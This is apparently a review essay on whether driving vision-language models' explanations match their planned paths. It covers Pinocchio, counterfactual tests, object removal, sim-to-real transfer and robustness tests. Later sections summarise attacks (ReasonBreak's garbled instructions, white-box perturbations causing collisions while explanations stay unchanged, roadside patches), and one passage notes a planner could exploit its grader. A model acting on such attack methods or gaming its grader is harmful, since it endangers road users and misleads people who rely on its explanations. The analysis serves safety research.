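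Their proposed remedy is Pinocchio, a small vision-language model that checks a planner's explanation step by step. The planner writes a description of the scene, a reason and a short label for the manoeuvre before it outputs a path. Pinocchio estimates whether each part fits the others, and the team used these estimates as a reward to train the planner with reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of outputs that passed each check on about 20,000 drives in Germany, after training on drives in the United States. The "text judge" column is for a planner rewarded by a general model that compared the planner's text with a reference answer.

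| Check | Before reinforcement learning | Reward for path accuracy | Reward from text judge | Reward for path accuracy and from Pinocchio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description fits the image | 48.0 | 51.7 | 76.9 | 69.2 |
| Reason fits the scene | 68.5 | 72.7 | 89.9 | 86.4 |
| Manoeuvre label fits the reason | 95.1 | 95.5 | 97.4 | 97.3 |
| Path fits the label | 60.1 | 73.6 | 78.3 | 82.5 |
| Path fits the reason | 43.2 | 59.1 | 64.8 | 71.1 |
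| All five | 27.7 | 43.4 | 57.5 | 61.4 |
| Average path error (metres) | 6.12 | 4.17 | 4.28 | 4.32 |

The reason and the label, which are both text, nearly always agreed. Most failures were mismatches between the text and the image or the path. A coherent explanation on its own is therefore little evidence that the text matches either one.

Training with Pinocchio raised the overall score by 18 points compared with training for path accuracy alone, but increased path error by about 15 centimetres. Part of the gain may come from fitting the grader's judgements, because Google's Gemini model both labelled the 40,000 examples that Pinocchio learned from and graded the final results. Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators on 87 to 95 per cent of the judgements in a sample of 100 traces. This supports its use, but Pinocchio could still learn Gemini's errors and the planner could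 exploit them.

Foutter and colleagues also painted hazards such as fires and fallen cyclists into 66 real scenes. They report that their planner responded with matching text and path 1.6 times as often as Alpamayo 1.5. The rates were 7.6% and 4.6%, or about five scenes against three, which is far too few to establish a difference. The low scores for both models are more informative. In one scene with an added cyclist, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would yield but steered without slowing down.

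### Starting from the model's own explanation

An explanation that names a pedestrian makes a prediction, namely that the model would act differently if the pedestrian weren't there. Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, turned this into an automatic test at Mercedes-Benz's North American research unit. The tester first asks a model a question about an image, then asks for the reason behind its answer. A language model extracts the visual features that the reason cites, and an image editor changes one of them while leaving the rest of the picture alone. Finally, the tester repeats the question with the edited image. For each cited feature i, the score is

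$$\mathrm{CCS}_i = \mathrm{PCS}_i \cdot \mathrm{NCC}_i$$

PCS is 1 if the new answer fits the edit, and NCC is 1 if the new explanation reflects it. Each is 0 otherwise, and the model gets credit only when both the answer and the explanation change to match the edit.

Ding and colleagues tried this on 120 everyday image questions, none chosen to test driving. Five models' average scores ranged from 0.44 for Llama 3.2 Vision to 0.67 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The scores depend on which model extracts the features and judges the answers. When Qwen3-235B replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro in that role, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell from 0.67 to 0.56. Changing the image editor made little difference.

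In this test the models explained their answers afterwards, so the explanations cannot have influenced the answers. The score instead measures whether the explanation names a feature that the answer depends on, which may be more useful to a crash investigator. The test would also expose the false explanation at the junction, because the car would still slow down with the pedestrian gone.

Manalu and colleagues' object-removal experiment comes close to applying this test to driving, but a full version would also have to measure how often the path changed to match.

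Driving scenes can also contain two causes that each justify the same manoeuvre, a problem that simple image questions mostly avoid. If a pedestrian is on the crosswalk and the light is red, the car should stop for either. Erasing only the pedestrian would leave the path unchanged, so the test would wrongly mark "stop for the pedestrian" as unfaithful. The tester would have to remove the two causes separately and then together.

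### Which objects the path depends on

A test that starts from the explanation can examine only what the explanation mentions. To find influences it omits, researchers can remove each object from a scene in turn and see which removals change the model's path. In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) did this for Alpamayo 1. They removed one object at a time from 210 nuScenes street scenes, producing about 3,000 edited images.

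Removing a bus moved the average path by 0.66 metres, a traffic light by 0.48, a person by 0.46 and a car by 0.35. Bigger objects tended to have more effect, but traffic lights had more effect than cars despite taking up little of the image. Red lights had more effect than green ones (0.76 metres against 0.23), although Panda and colleagues could identify the colour of only 119 of the 531 lights. These averages suggest that the model responds to the kinds of object a driver would.

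The results for individual objects are much less reliable. When Panda and colleagues repeated the analysis with three random seeds, only 40 per cent of the objects ranked among a scene's three most influential stayed in the top three. In one scene the most influential object was a tennis racket, and in another a pedestrian who had already crossed ranked above one stepping into the car's path. An investigator who relied on a single run could easily blame the wrong object. Repainting a patch of empty road in the same way would show how much of each shift comes from the editing and from chance.

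Panda and colleagues also found that 49 per cent of removals brought the model's best path closer to the human driver's. They take this as a sign that the model responds to the scene as a whole. But one would also expect about half if most removals just nudged the path at random.

The rankings may not apply to normal driving. The test gave Alpamayo 1 only one still image from the front camera and blanked the other cameras, so each object's influence may be quite different when the model has its full view.

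About 17 per cent of object removals moved the path substantially but had little effect on the last token before the action expert takes over. The action expert also uses earlier tokens, so an object can affect the path without leaving a clear trace in the last one. A monitor that checked only the last token would miss these influences.

Panda and colleagues leave the comparison with the model's text to future work. That comparison could resolve much of the doubt about the 94 missed pedestrians in the audit. If erasing an unmentioned pedestrian changes the path by more than chance would, the explanation left out something the model used. If the path stays the same and the pedestrian was in the car's way, the model may have overlooked somebody it should have braked for, unless there was another reason to brake. If the path stays the same and the pedestrian was walking away along the pavement,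 neither the driving nor the explanation is at fault.

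## Carrying skills from simulation to real roads by adversarial training

Explanations matter most after a crash or a near miss, but recorded drives contain few of either. Developers can safely stage many in a simulator, though skills learned there often fail on real streets. In *CoC-VLA*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language-action (VLA) driving model on clips from the CARLA simulator and tested it on real drives from nuScenes. Over three-second plans, its average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between the planned and actual positions, was 17.33 metres. A plan to stand still would have had about the same error if the human driver was travelling at 10 metres per second.

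Researchers call this the sim-to-real gap. The survey *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) divides it into differences in what the sensors record, such as light, textures and noise, and differences in how the machine responds, such as friction and control delays. Zhang and colleagues work on the differences in what the cameras record. They use adversarial domain transfer to try to give a model trained on real drives the simulator-trained model's ability to handle rare events.

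### From synthetic pictures to real ones

The method comes from *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014). Ganin and Lempitsky wanted to train image classifiers on labelled synthetic images and use them on unlabelled real ones. Their network has three parts. A feature extractor turns an image into a list of numbers called features. A label predictor uses the features to predict what the image shows, and a discriminator uses the same features to predict whether the image is synthetic or real.

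The label predictor and the discriminator each learn to reduce their own errors. The feature extractor learns to reduce the label predictor's errors and to increase the discriminator's:

$$\min_{f,\,y}\;\max_{d}\;\big[L_{\text{label}}(f,y) - \lambda\,L_{\text{domain}}(f,d)\big]$$

Here f, y and d are the parameters of the extractor, the label predictor and the discriminator, each L is a measure of error, and λ sets how much the extractor cares about fooling the discriminator. Each training step changes the extractor by

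$$f \leftarrow f - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{label}}}{\partial f} - \lambda\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{domain}}}{\partial f}\right)$$

where μ is the step size. The minus sign before λ is essential. Without it, as Ganin and Lempitsky warn, training would make the features of the two domains less alike. Developers can get the same effect by swapping the domain labels in the extractor's loss, so that it improves when the discriminator takes a real image for a synthetic one.

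A classifier trained on 100,000 synthetic images of traffic signs recognised 74 per cent of real signs. Adversarial training raised this to 89 per cent, while training on labelled real signs gave nearly 100 per cent. Adversarial training failed to adapt a classifier from handwritten digits to photographed house numbers, although it worked in the other direction.

### Why matched features can carry wrong labels

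The standard theory limits the error on the target domain (real roads) in terms of the error on the source domain (the simulator). Leaving out a term for sample size, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give the bound as

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + J$$

where h is the predictor, the two ε are its error rates, and d is the distance between the domains. J is the joint error, the smallest total error that any single predictor could achieve on both domains. Adversarial training reduces d, and ordinary training reduces the source error. Neither controls J, which developers cannot measure without labels from the target domain.

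Zhao and colleagues show how matching features can increase J, using an example in which each input is a single number. Source inputs lie between −1 and 0, and the correct label is 1 in the upper half of that range and 0 in the lower half. Target inputs lie between 1 and 2, and the correct label is 1 in the lower half and 0 in the upper half. The rule "answer 1 between −0.5 and 1.5, and 0 elsewhere" is always right in both domains, so J is zero. If the feature extractor adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input, both sets are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and no discriminator can tell them apart. But a feature of 0.8 should now be labelled 1 if it came from the source and 0 if it came from the target. At every feature value, any answer is wrong in one of the domains, so J rises to 1.

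For driving, a more likely problem is that the correct actions occur at different rates in the two domains, because developers use simulators to make emergencies more frequent. Suppose emergency braking is right in 40 per cent of simulated clips and 5 per cent of real ones. If the features match perfectly, any planner that uses them will brake equally often in both domains. A planner that is always right in the simulator will therefore brake in 40 per cent of real clips and be wrong in at least 35 per cent of real clips. In *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020) prove a general version of this result. When the correct labels have different frequencies in the two domains, the better the features match, the higher the minimum combined error. They call methods that only match features and reduce source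 error "fundamentally flawed" in such cases.

Adversarial adaptation may also fail for rare events. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) shows that adaptation can be impossible when the domains don't overlap, unless developers make further assumptions. If the real recordings contain no crashes, training may match the features of a simulated crash with those of something harmless. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) gives a case in which adversarial adaptation does worse than random guessing, although training on the source domain alone would have worked.

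These results apply less directly to CoC-VLA because its student learns from labelled real drives. The labels should correct a bad match in ordinary traffic, but they can do little to correct one in the rare events that are the reason for using a simulator.

### CoC-VLA's teacher, student and discriminator

Zhang and colleagues build the teacher and the student from LLaVA-v1.5, a general 7-billion-parameter model for images and text. Each model receives images from six cameras and a fixed series of questions about what is near the car, what the closest object will do next, whether it is a threat and what the car should do. It answers them in order, then writes its trajectory as coordinates. Zhang and colleagues call the answer a chain of causality. Because the text comes before the coordinates, it can influence them, as in AutoVLA.

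A filter then reduces the answer to its conclusion, for example that there is a threat ahead and the car should slow down, and adds this to the prompt for the next frame. The cached sentence uses far fewer tokens than earlier images would. Leaving it out raised the ADE from 1.44 to 1.53 metres, while caching two frames instead of one made no clear difference. But the next plan starts from a conclusion without the reasoning behind it, and a false "no threat" can pass from one frame to the next.

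The teacher first learns from 600 CARLA clips. The student, the only model that would go into a car, learns separately from nuScenes drives with questions and answers in the same format. Then two steps alternate. In the first, the teacher processes simulated clips, the student processes real ones, and only the discriminator changes as it learns to tell their features apart. In the second, the discriminator stays fixed and the student learns from both its error on the driving task and the discriminator's loss.

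Most of the simulated clips do not show emergencies. Of the 600 clips, 370 show normal driving, and 87 of the other 230 are included because of fog or rain. The set also contains 28 pedestrian intrusions, 11 accidents and 3 bicycle intrusions.

### A training rule with a missing sign

Zhang and colleagues write the loss for the student's step as

$$l_{\text{step 2}} = l_{\text{VLM}} + l_d$$

where the terms are the driving loss and the discriminator's loss. In the discriminator's own step, the loss is $l_d$ alone. If $l_d$ means the same thing in both steps, the student learns to help the discriminator, which is the mistake that Ganin and Lempitsky warn about. The code may well reverse the sign or swap the labels, but Zhang and colleagues describe neither.

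The main text and the appendix also differ on the data used in this step. In the main text the student processes only real images, while in the appendix it processes both real and simulated ones. With only real images and the labels swapped, the student would learn to make its features for real streets resemble the teacher's features for simulated ones. With both kinds of image, it could learn to make its own features for real and simulated streets resemble each other. In either case, the discriminator learned from features produced by two different networks, so it may have learned to tell the networks apart rather than the kinds of street.

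The mathematics in the paper doesn't resolve this. It resembles work by Acuna, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *f-Domain-Adversarial Learning*, who estimate the distance between domains from the inequality

$$D_\phi(S\,\|\,T) \;\ge\; \sup_{u}\;\Big(\mathbb{E}_{S}[u(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{T}[\phi^{*}(u(x))]\Big)$$

Here φ is a convex function that defines the distance, φ* is its Fenchel conjugate (a second function computed from φ), and u is any function that gives each example a score. Training a discriminator means searching for the u that best separates the domains. Zhang and colleagues instead define the discrepancy as the model's average loss on simulated data minus its average loss on real data. This difference is zero whenever the two average losses are equal, even if the features from the two domains have nothing in common. Their derivation also introduces a matrix that converts simulated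 outputs into real ones, then uses nearly the same symbol for a Fenchel conjugate, which is defined for a convex function, not a matrix.

The derivation ends in a formula that both minimises and maximises, as Ganin and Lempitsky's does, but the stated loss for the student only minimises. One sentence of the analysis repeats a warning from Tachet des Combes and colleagues almost word for word but leaves out the words "are fundamentally flawed". Even a correct derivation would not show that the joint error is small, which Acuna and colleagues point out is necessary even when the features match perfectly.

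It is also unclear how the student would learn what to do in an emergency. In Ganin and Lempitsky's method, the label predictor learns directly from the source labels, and matching features across domains lets it apply what it learned to the target domain. If CoC-VLA's student takes its driving loss only from real drives, as the main text implies, simulated data affects the student only through the discriminator. The discriminator's signal can indicate that the student's features differ from the teacher's, but it doesn't specify that the student should brake when a cyclist falls. The evidence that the method works therefore has to come from the driving scores.

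### What the driving scores support

Zhang and colleagues tested five ways of training on nuScenes. They also retrained DriveLM, an earlier model that answers linked questions about a scene. The retrained model had an ADE of 1.71 metres and a collision rate of 1.87 per cent.

| Training | ADE (metres) | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated drives only (the teacher) | 17.33 | Not given |
| Real drives only (the student) | 1.66 | 1.80% |
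| Simulated and real drives mixed | 1.84 | 1.96% |
| Simulated drives, then real ones | 1.60 | 1.73% |
| Adversarial transfer | 1.44 | 1.58% |

The fairest comparison is with the model trained on simulated drives and then real ones, because it used the same two sources. Compared with that model, the adversarial model had an ADE 16 centimetres (10 per cent) lower and collisions in 1.5 fewer frames per thousand. Zhang and colleagues do not report the spread over repeated runs, so we cannot tell how much of this difference is due to chance. The adversarial model also had an extra stage of training. Training the student for the same extra time without a discriminator would have shown whether the discriminator caused the gain.

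In the appendix, Zhang and colleagues report a small test of rare events. They set aside 122 difficult nuScenes scenes, including pedestrians walking into the road and a construction worker stopping the car to let a truck through. They say they trained on the easier scenes, but they later say they trained on the difficult ones too.

| Model | ADE (metres) | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Student without transfer | 2.08 | 2.16% |
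| Model that can only plan straight ahead | 2.89 | 3.61% |
| Adversarial transfer | 1.73 | 1.92% |

The ADE fell by 17 per cent in difficult scenes, compared with 13 per cent on the full test set. This larger gain is consistent with the student having learned something from simulated emergencies. But the relative fall in collisions was about the same in both tests (11 and 12 per cent), and the difficult test leaves out the model that learned from simulated drives and then real ones, which might have improved just as much. The examples Zhang and colleagues list are obstructions and intrusions, not crashes, so they provide little evidence about whether the student can avoid a crash.

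All these scores are open-loop, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, so a plan that extends the car's recent motion can score well. The cached sentence may help the model produce such a plan, since it often records whether the car was keeping its speed or slowing down.

### Grading explanations by shared words

The claim that CoC-VLA is explainable rests mainly on language scores. The best known is BLEU, which counts how many words or short sequences of words in the model's answer also occur in a reference answer, and penalizes answers that are too short. BLEU-1 counts single words, and BLEU-4 counts sequences of up to four words.

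Suppose the reference is "there is a pedestrian ahead so the car should slow down". An answer that changes "a pedestrian" to "no pedestrian" shares 10 of its 11 words with the reference, even though it contradicts the only reason for slowing. "Brake for the person in front" shares only one of its six words but is correct. Answers that follow a template, as CoC-VLA's do, share many words with the reference regardless of what the model has detected.

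Zhang and colleagues' own results show the problem. "Accuracy" in this table is the share of questions answered correctly.

| Model | BLEU-1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DriveLM, retrained | 72.64 | 36.67 |
| Simulated and real drives mixed | 71.98 | 73.13 |
| Adversarial transfer | 74.06 | 75.31 |

DriveLM scores higher on BLEU-1 than the model trained on mixed data, even though that model answered twice as many questions correctly. Accuracy is therefore much more informative, but it is still measured by comparing the text with a reference, without considering the trajectory. Zhang and colleagues did not edit the text or erase objects from the images to see whether the path changed. In their examples the answers fit the paths, but other driving VLAs also produce answers that fit the paths when the text has little influence on the path.

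### Reasons that come from the simulator

Simulators have an advantage for explanations because the driver is often a program, and developers can look up which rule made it brake. *ReGen* (2025) describes DriveCoT, a CARLA dataset whose reasoning labels come from a rule-based driver. Such labels can be faithful accounts of the program's decisions, which can't be guaranteed when the driver is human.

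The program's reasons may still be useless to a model that learns from them. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) point out in *LEAD* that CARLA's expert drivers know the exact position of every road user, including those that no camera can see. The expert may brake for a pedestrian hidden behind a van. The learning model's camera images then show only a van and an empty road, but the label is to brake for a pedestrian. The model can fit that label only by learning to brake and say "pedestrian" on certain streets. When they restricted the expert to what the cameras could show and made it more cautious where perception is uncertain, the same learner's driving score on long CARLA routes rose from 23 to 34, although the expert itself drove no better than before. Their models write no text, so they did not measure how hidden causes affect explanations.

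Adversarial transfer could carry this habit onto real roads. Suppose a simulated intrusion usually starts with a parked van and a narrow street. Training against the discriminator pushes the student to represent real streets as the teacher represents simulated ones, so a real street with a parked van may produce features that accompanied an intrusion in simulation. The student could then write "a pedestrian may enter, slow down" where there is no pedestrian, giving a cause that held in the simulator but not on this street. Its slower path would agree with the text, so a check of reasoning-action consistency would find nothing wrong.

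The range of scenes makes this more likely. *ReGen* notes that DriveCoT's scenarios place objects directly in the car's path, so the right response is to slow down. A model that learns causes from such data may treat any object near the road as a reason to brake. Nobody has measured whether this happens in CoC-VLA. A simple start would be to compare how often the student mentions absent pedestrians before and after adversarial training.

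Some developers carry over the simulator's frequencies on purpose. Bui, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Traffic Scene Understanding by Decoupling Semantics from Caption Generation with V-JEPA*, trained a system on synthetic traffic videos to answer questions about real ones. Their system gives each possible answer a a similarity score s and then adjusts it:

$$s'(a) = s(a) + 0.02\,\log P(a \mid q) + 0.12\,\log P(a \mid q, \varphi)$$

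Here P is how often answer a occurs in the synthetic data for question q, overall and in phase φ of the event. Bui and colleagues say the weights are small enough not to override the visual evidence, and they adjust only answers in which the system has low confidence. But an answer with a frequency of 60 per cent gains about 0.35 over one at 5 per cent, on a scale from −1 to 1. That could easily decide an uncertain case. If pedestrians in the synthetic videos usually fail to notice the car, the system will be biased towards giving that answer about real pedestrians too.

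### Other routes from simulation to the road

Even with this adjustment, Bui and colleagues' system answered 87 per cent of the questions correctly and came first in its track of the 2026 AI City Challenge. They kept a large video encoder frozen and trained only small components around it, so the synthetic data could not overwrite what the encoder had learned from other video. A language model then turned the answers into descriptions of the pedestrian and the vehicle. This is the best evidence so far that the ability to describe traffic can carry over from simulation to real images. However, the system describes events and doesn't drive, so it has no driving decisions to explain.

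Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied Scene Understanding for Vision Language Models via MetaVQA*, also found that fine-tuning a model only on simulated images improved its answers to questions about real driving images. Transfer was easier than in CoC-VLA because the simulated scenes recreate recorded traffic and numbered boxes mark the relevant objects in every image, so the model doesn't have to find them. The training answers include an explanation, but the researchers didn't evaluate the model's explanations.

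For planning, developers can avoid part of the problem by choosing what to transfer from simulation. In *LEAD*, the real-world models learned from CARLA's labels for objects and roads but not from its expert's driving, because the expert and human drivers have different styles. Scores rose on three tests with real data (from 85.4 to 86.4 on NAVSIM v1, for example), though none of the tests involved driving a real car. The difference in style may also explain why mixing simulated and real drives made CoC-VLA's student worse, since the mixture included the simulated driver's trajectories.

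Other methods change the images. *Sim2Real Diffusion* (2025) uses a generative model to translate between simulated and real appearance, and handles the vehicle's response separately by calibrating a digital copy of the vehicle. The survey of vision-language-action models also describes randomising the simulator's appearance, generating varied versions of real scenes, and replacing colour images with maps of depth and object type. Each could affect explanations differently. A translated image might lose the pedestrian that its label gives as the reason for braking. A depth map doesn't show whether a traffic light is red, so a model that receives only such maps could write "stop for the red light" without having seen the colour.

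Developers can also work in the opposite direction, using real recordings to make the simulator more realistic. *From Virtual Environments to Real-World Trials* (2026) treats this as a complement to transfer. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) comes closest to real-road use, with a modular method for moving driving policies from CARLA to a real vehicle. But even if a policy drives well after the move, its decisions may not have the same basis as they did in simulation.

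A direct test would begin in the simulator, where developers can remove a pedestrian without leaving a shadow and check whether the expert would still have braked. They could first confirm that removing the pedestrian changes both the teacher's text and its path. They could then erase pedestrians from real images and see whether the student's text and path change as often as the teacher's did in simulation, with and without adversarial training. If the text still changed but the path no longer did, the explanations would have transferred from the simulator without their connection to the driving.

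## How degraded sensors and deliberate attacks affect text and trajectory

A driving model's inputs also change when fog thickens, a camera sensor becomes noisy or somebody puts a pattern designed to mislead the model on a bus shelter. To measure the effect, researchers run the model on the same scene with and without the disturbance and compare the text and the planned path. Each can change or stay the same, which gives four outcomes. Suppose a car is approaching a crosswalk and, with clear images, the model writes "yield to the pedestrian" and plans to brake.

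| Text | Path | With the disturbance, the model | What a reader of the text would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | Holds | Writes "yield to the pedestrian" and brakes | Nothing, and nothing is wrong |
| Changes | Changes | Writes "the road is clear" and drives on | A false statement that explains the driving |
| Changes | Holds | Writes "the road is clear" and brakes | A false statement that doesn't fit the driving |
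| Holds | Changes | Writes "yield to the pedestrian" and drives on | Nothing, until the car fails to slow |

For anyone who relies on the text, the most dangerous outcome is that the path changes but the text does not. A passenger or remote supervisor who reads "yield to the pedestrian" has good reason to expect braking. After a crash, an investigator would find a correct description of the pedestrian in the log and might look for a fault in the brakes. If the text changes too, anyone who can see the pedestrian can at least tell that the text is false.

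An output holds if it matches the output for undisturbed images, even if both are wrong. A model that misses a pedestrian in both clear weather and fog therefore counts as stable. A change can also be an improvement, since a car should slow down in thick fog.

### Fog, darkness and noise

In *Lost in Fog* (2026), NVIDIA researchers Priyadershi and Frtunikj ran Alpamayo R1 on 1,996 recorded drives, first with clear images and then with each of eight artificial disturbances: four strengths of random pixel noise, a darker picture, a brighter picture, light fog and heavy fog. They did about 18,000 runs in total. On average, the model's path moved by 21.8 metres when a disturbance changed its explanation and by 4.1 metres when the explanation stayed the same.

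These distances are easy to misread. Priyadershi and Frtunikj define the deviation as the norm of the difference between two whole trajectories, which for a plan of 64 points is

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{64}\lVert p_t - p'_t\rVert^2}$$

where $p_t$ and $p'_t$ are the planned positions with and without the disturbance. A path that is 1 metre off at every point therefore has a deviation of 8 metres. Dividing by 8 gives a typical gap of about 2.7 metres when the text changed and 0.5 metres when it didn't. Priyadershi and Frtunikj treat a deviation above 5 metres as unsafe and describe it as enough to cross several lanes at highway speed, but it corresponds to a typical gap of only about 0.6 metres.

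The table gives each of the four outcomes as a percentage of runs. These percentages were not reported directly, but they follow from the reported rates of changed text and of deviations above 5 metres.

| Disturbance | Both hold | Both change | Only text changes | Only path changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 79 | 14 | 3 | 4 |
| Weakest noise | 78 | 15 | 3 | 4 |
| Bright | 59 | 25 | 7 | 9 |
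| Heavy fog | 47 | 28 | 5 | 19 |
| Dark | 42 | 33 | 6 | 19 |
| Strongest noise | 21 | 45 | 8 | 26 |
| All eight | 50 | 28 | 6 | 15 |

The text and the path either both changed or both stayed the same in nearly four-fifths of all runs. In the rest, the path changed alone nearly three times as often as the text did. With the strongest noise, the path changed in 55 per cent of the runs where the text stayed the same, so an unchanged explanation was no evidence of an unchanged path. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest that when the images carry little information, the language side of the model defaults to common sentences. That fits Feng and colleagues' finding that Alpamayo often reuses a sentence for very different plans.

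In one typical case where both the text and the trajectory changed, the model no longer mentioned the vehicle ahead. It instead wrote "Keep lane to continue driving since no critical agent needs attention" and left out the necessary braking.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj use darkness as their main example of the text changing while the path holds. Explanations changed in 39 per cent of the dark runs, while the average distance from the human driver's path rose by only 5 centimetres. But a path can move without changing that distance. A plan that shifts from 2 metres left of the driver's path to 2 metres right has the same error. By the 5-metre measure, over half of the paths moved in the dark, and the text changed without the path moving in only 6 per cent of runs. The same caution applies to overtaking scenes, where 58 per cent of explanations changed while the error rose by 14 centimetres at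 most.

The count of changed texts can also include texts whose meaning stayed the same, because a single different word was enough for a text to count as changed. Priyadershi and Frtunikj report that nearly all changed explanations had a different action word or object, but a different action word can describe the same action, as when "slow down" becomes "decelerate". Mayumu and colleagues probably counted even smaller changes in their audit, in which both outputs changed in 83 per cent of runs with blurred and partly covered images.

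### What the 0.99 correlation leaves out

*Lost in Fog* reports a correlation of 0.99 between changed explanations and path deviation when it compares averages for the eight types of disturbance, and 0.53 across individual runs. On average, the types of disturbance that change more explanations also move paths further, which would be expected if strong disturbances affect everything more than weak ones.

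The average rates at which text and trajectory change can be perfectly correlated even if the two never change on the same drive. For example, if three levels of fog change the text in 10, 20 and 40 drives out of 100, and the trajectory in 10, 20 and 40 other drives, the correlation across fog levels is exactly 1.

A passenger is on one drive, so only the correlation of 0.53 bears on whether to trust the text. Squared, it means that whether the text changed accounts for 28 per cent of the variation in path deviation. The correlation varied by type of disturbance, from 0.64 in light fog to 0.38 with the strongest noise, so the text was least informative when the images were most degraded.

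Even the 0.53 may be too high, because of how Alpamayo uses random numbers. It uses them to choose its words and then to create the noise from which each path starts. Priyadershi and Frtunikj reset the random seed before every run, so the two runs they compared started with the same numbers. But if both steps draw on one sequence, a longer or shorter text means the planner gets different numbers, and the path starts from different noise. The path would then move whenever the text changed length, even if neither the words nor the fog affected the planner.

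The study's tests of image filters suggest that this effect could be large. Without a filter, the average deviation was 21 to 24 metres in fog, in the dark and at two strengths of noise, so it barely depended on the disturbance. It was also close to the 21.8 metres found for changed text. Running the model on clear images with different seeds would show how much of the deviation comes from chance.

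Priyadershi and Frtunikj also cut the reasoning off after a single token. The average error rose from 2.01 to 2.31 metres with clear images and from 2.23 to 2.53 metres with the strongest noise. The increase was 30 centimetres in both cases, so there is no sign that reasoning protects the path more when the images get worse. As in Manalu and colleagues' deletion test, the model may also plan worse without the text only because it was trained with it.

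### Fluent answers without an image

Text that holds up when images are degraded is reassuring only if it depends on the images. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, using DriveBench, a set of 20,498 questions and answers about street scenes. Twelve vision-language models answered the questions with clear images, with images corrupted in 15 ways (such as snow, water on the lens and lost frames), and with no images. The models planned no paths, so the test covers only the text.

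The models' answers scored about as well without an image as with a clear one. The models wrote fluent answers from general knowledge of traffic and hints in the questions. Neither word-overlap scores nor grades from a GPT model revealed this.

Part of the problem was the data researchers normally use. In DriveLM, from which Xie and colleagues built DriveBench, "going straight" is the correct answer to 78.6 per cent of questions about the car's next move, so a model that always gives this answer can reach that score without any visual input. For DriveBench, Xie and colleagues balanced the answers and removed questions that could not be answered from a single image. But they favoured questions that GPT-4o, one of the models they tested, could already answer, which may have inflated its scores.

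The models could often identify a corrupted image when asked, but they didn't mention the corruption otherwise. Priyadershi and Frtunikj found the same in Alpamayo, which described the lane ahead as clear with equal confidence whether the images were clean or degraded. A passenger therefore cannot take the lack of a warning in the text as a sign that the cameras are working. The text may even stay the same because the images have stopped influencing it. "Keep distance to the lead vehicle" is appropriate in most traffic, so a model that writes it whatever the images show will usually be right in dense fog as well.

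### Garbled instructions

Unlike fog, an attacker looks for the disturbance that does the most damage. The danger depends partly on the access an attack requires. A white-box attack requires the model's weights, a query-based attack requires only the ability to submit inputs and see the outputs, and a transfer attack requires neither because the attacker prepares it on another model. The test setting also matters. Digital tests alter the data that reach the model, simulated tests place an altered object in a virtual street, and physical tests use a real object and a real camera.

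In a white-box digital test, Feng and colleagues got Alpamayo 1.5 to plan a new collision in 52.6 per cent of 154 scenes while its explanation stayed word for word the same.

In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) attacked Alpamayo by garbling the short written instruction it receives with its camera images, much as a poor speech-to-text system might. They kept the instruction readable and left the images unchanged. They could query the model but not inspect its internals. For each of 195 recorded drives, they tried up to 100 garbled versions and counted a success if any version had the intended effect.

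| Result | Alpamayo 1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation changed in meaning | 83.6% | 42.2% |
| Explanation at least twice as long | 24.8% | 10.2% |
| No explanation | 4.7% | 8.8% |
| Path error rose by more than 1 metre | 33.6% | 11.5% |
| Change in collision rate where the explanation changed in meaning | −0.9 points | 0.0 points |
| Change in collision rate where the path error rose | +5.8 points | +10.7 points |

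Teymoorianfard and colleagues found only a weak correlation between how far the reasoning shifted and how far the path shifted. Planned collisions became more common where the attack had worsened the path, but not where it had changed the overall meaning of the explanation. The parts of an explanation, such as the object it named and the action it proposed, did tend to change together. A garbled instruction could therefore produce a new, coherent explanation that had little to do with the new path.

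Some of the attack successes may be due to chance, since a new random seed alone often changes Alpamayo's explanation. With up to 100 attempts per drive, at least one large random change is likely. Repeating the clean instruction 100 times would show how often such changes occur without an attack.

Clean instructions with a malicious meaning had almost no effect on either model. The form of the text mattered more than its content, much as ORION's path changed when words were scrambled or repeated.

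Longer explanations can cause harm even if both outputs are correct, because the car keeps moving while the model writes.

Teymoorianfard and colleagues then let the models drive in 50 AlpaSim scenes, garbling the instruction once at random for each plan without searching for the most harmful version. The car strayed substantially further from the recorded path in 72 per cent of scenes with Alpamayo 1 and 48 per cent with Alpamayo 1.5. The attack's success rate against explanations was 48 to 62 per cent for Alpamayo 1 and 40 to 44 per cent for Alpamayo 1.5, depending on which part of the explanation was counted. The paper's abstract gives 89 per cent for reasoning in closed-loop simulation, but that figure comes from the recorded drives.

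Alpamayo 1 had three or four more collisions than it did with clean instructions. Just before its only wrong-lane incident, the car was about a metre further off course than in the undisturbed run, but the explanation had hardly changed. Before its six off-road incidents, the explanations had changed but the path had not. These incidents are too few to establish a pattern, but they include both kinds of mismatch between text and path.

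### Patterns beside the road and on other cars

An attacker who can't reach a car's software can still change what its cameras see. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) tested patterns on virtual advertising panels in the CARLA simulator. The researchers had query access to three driving models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD. They chose printable colours and sizes but never printed the patterns.

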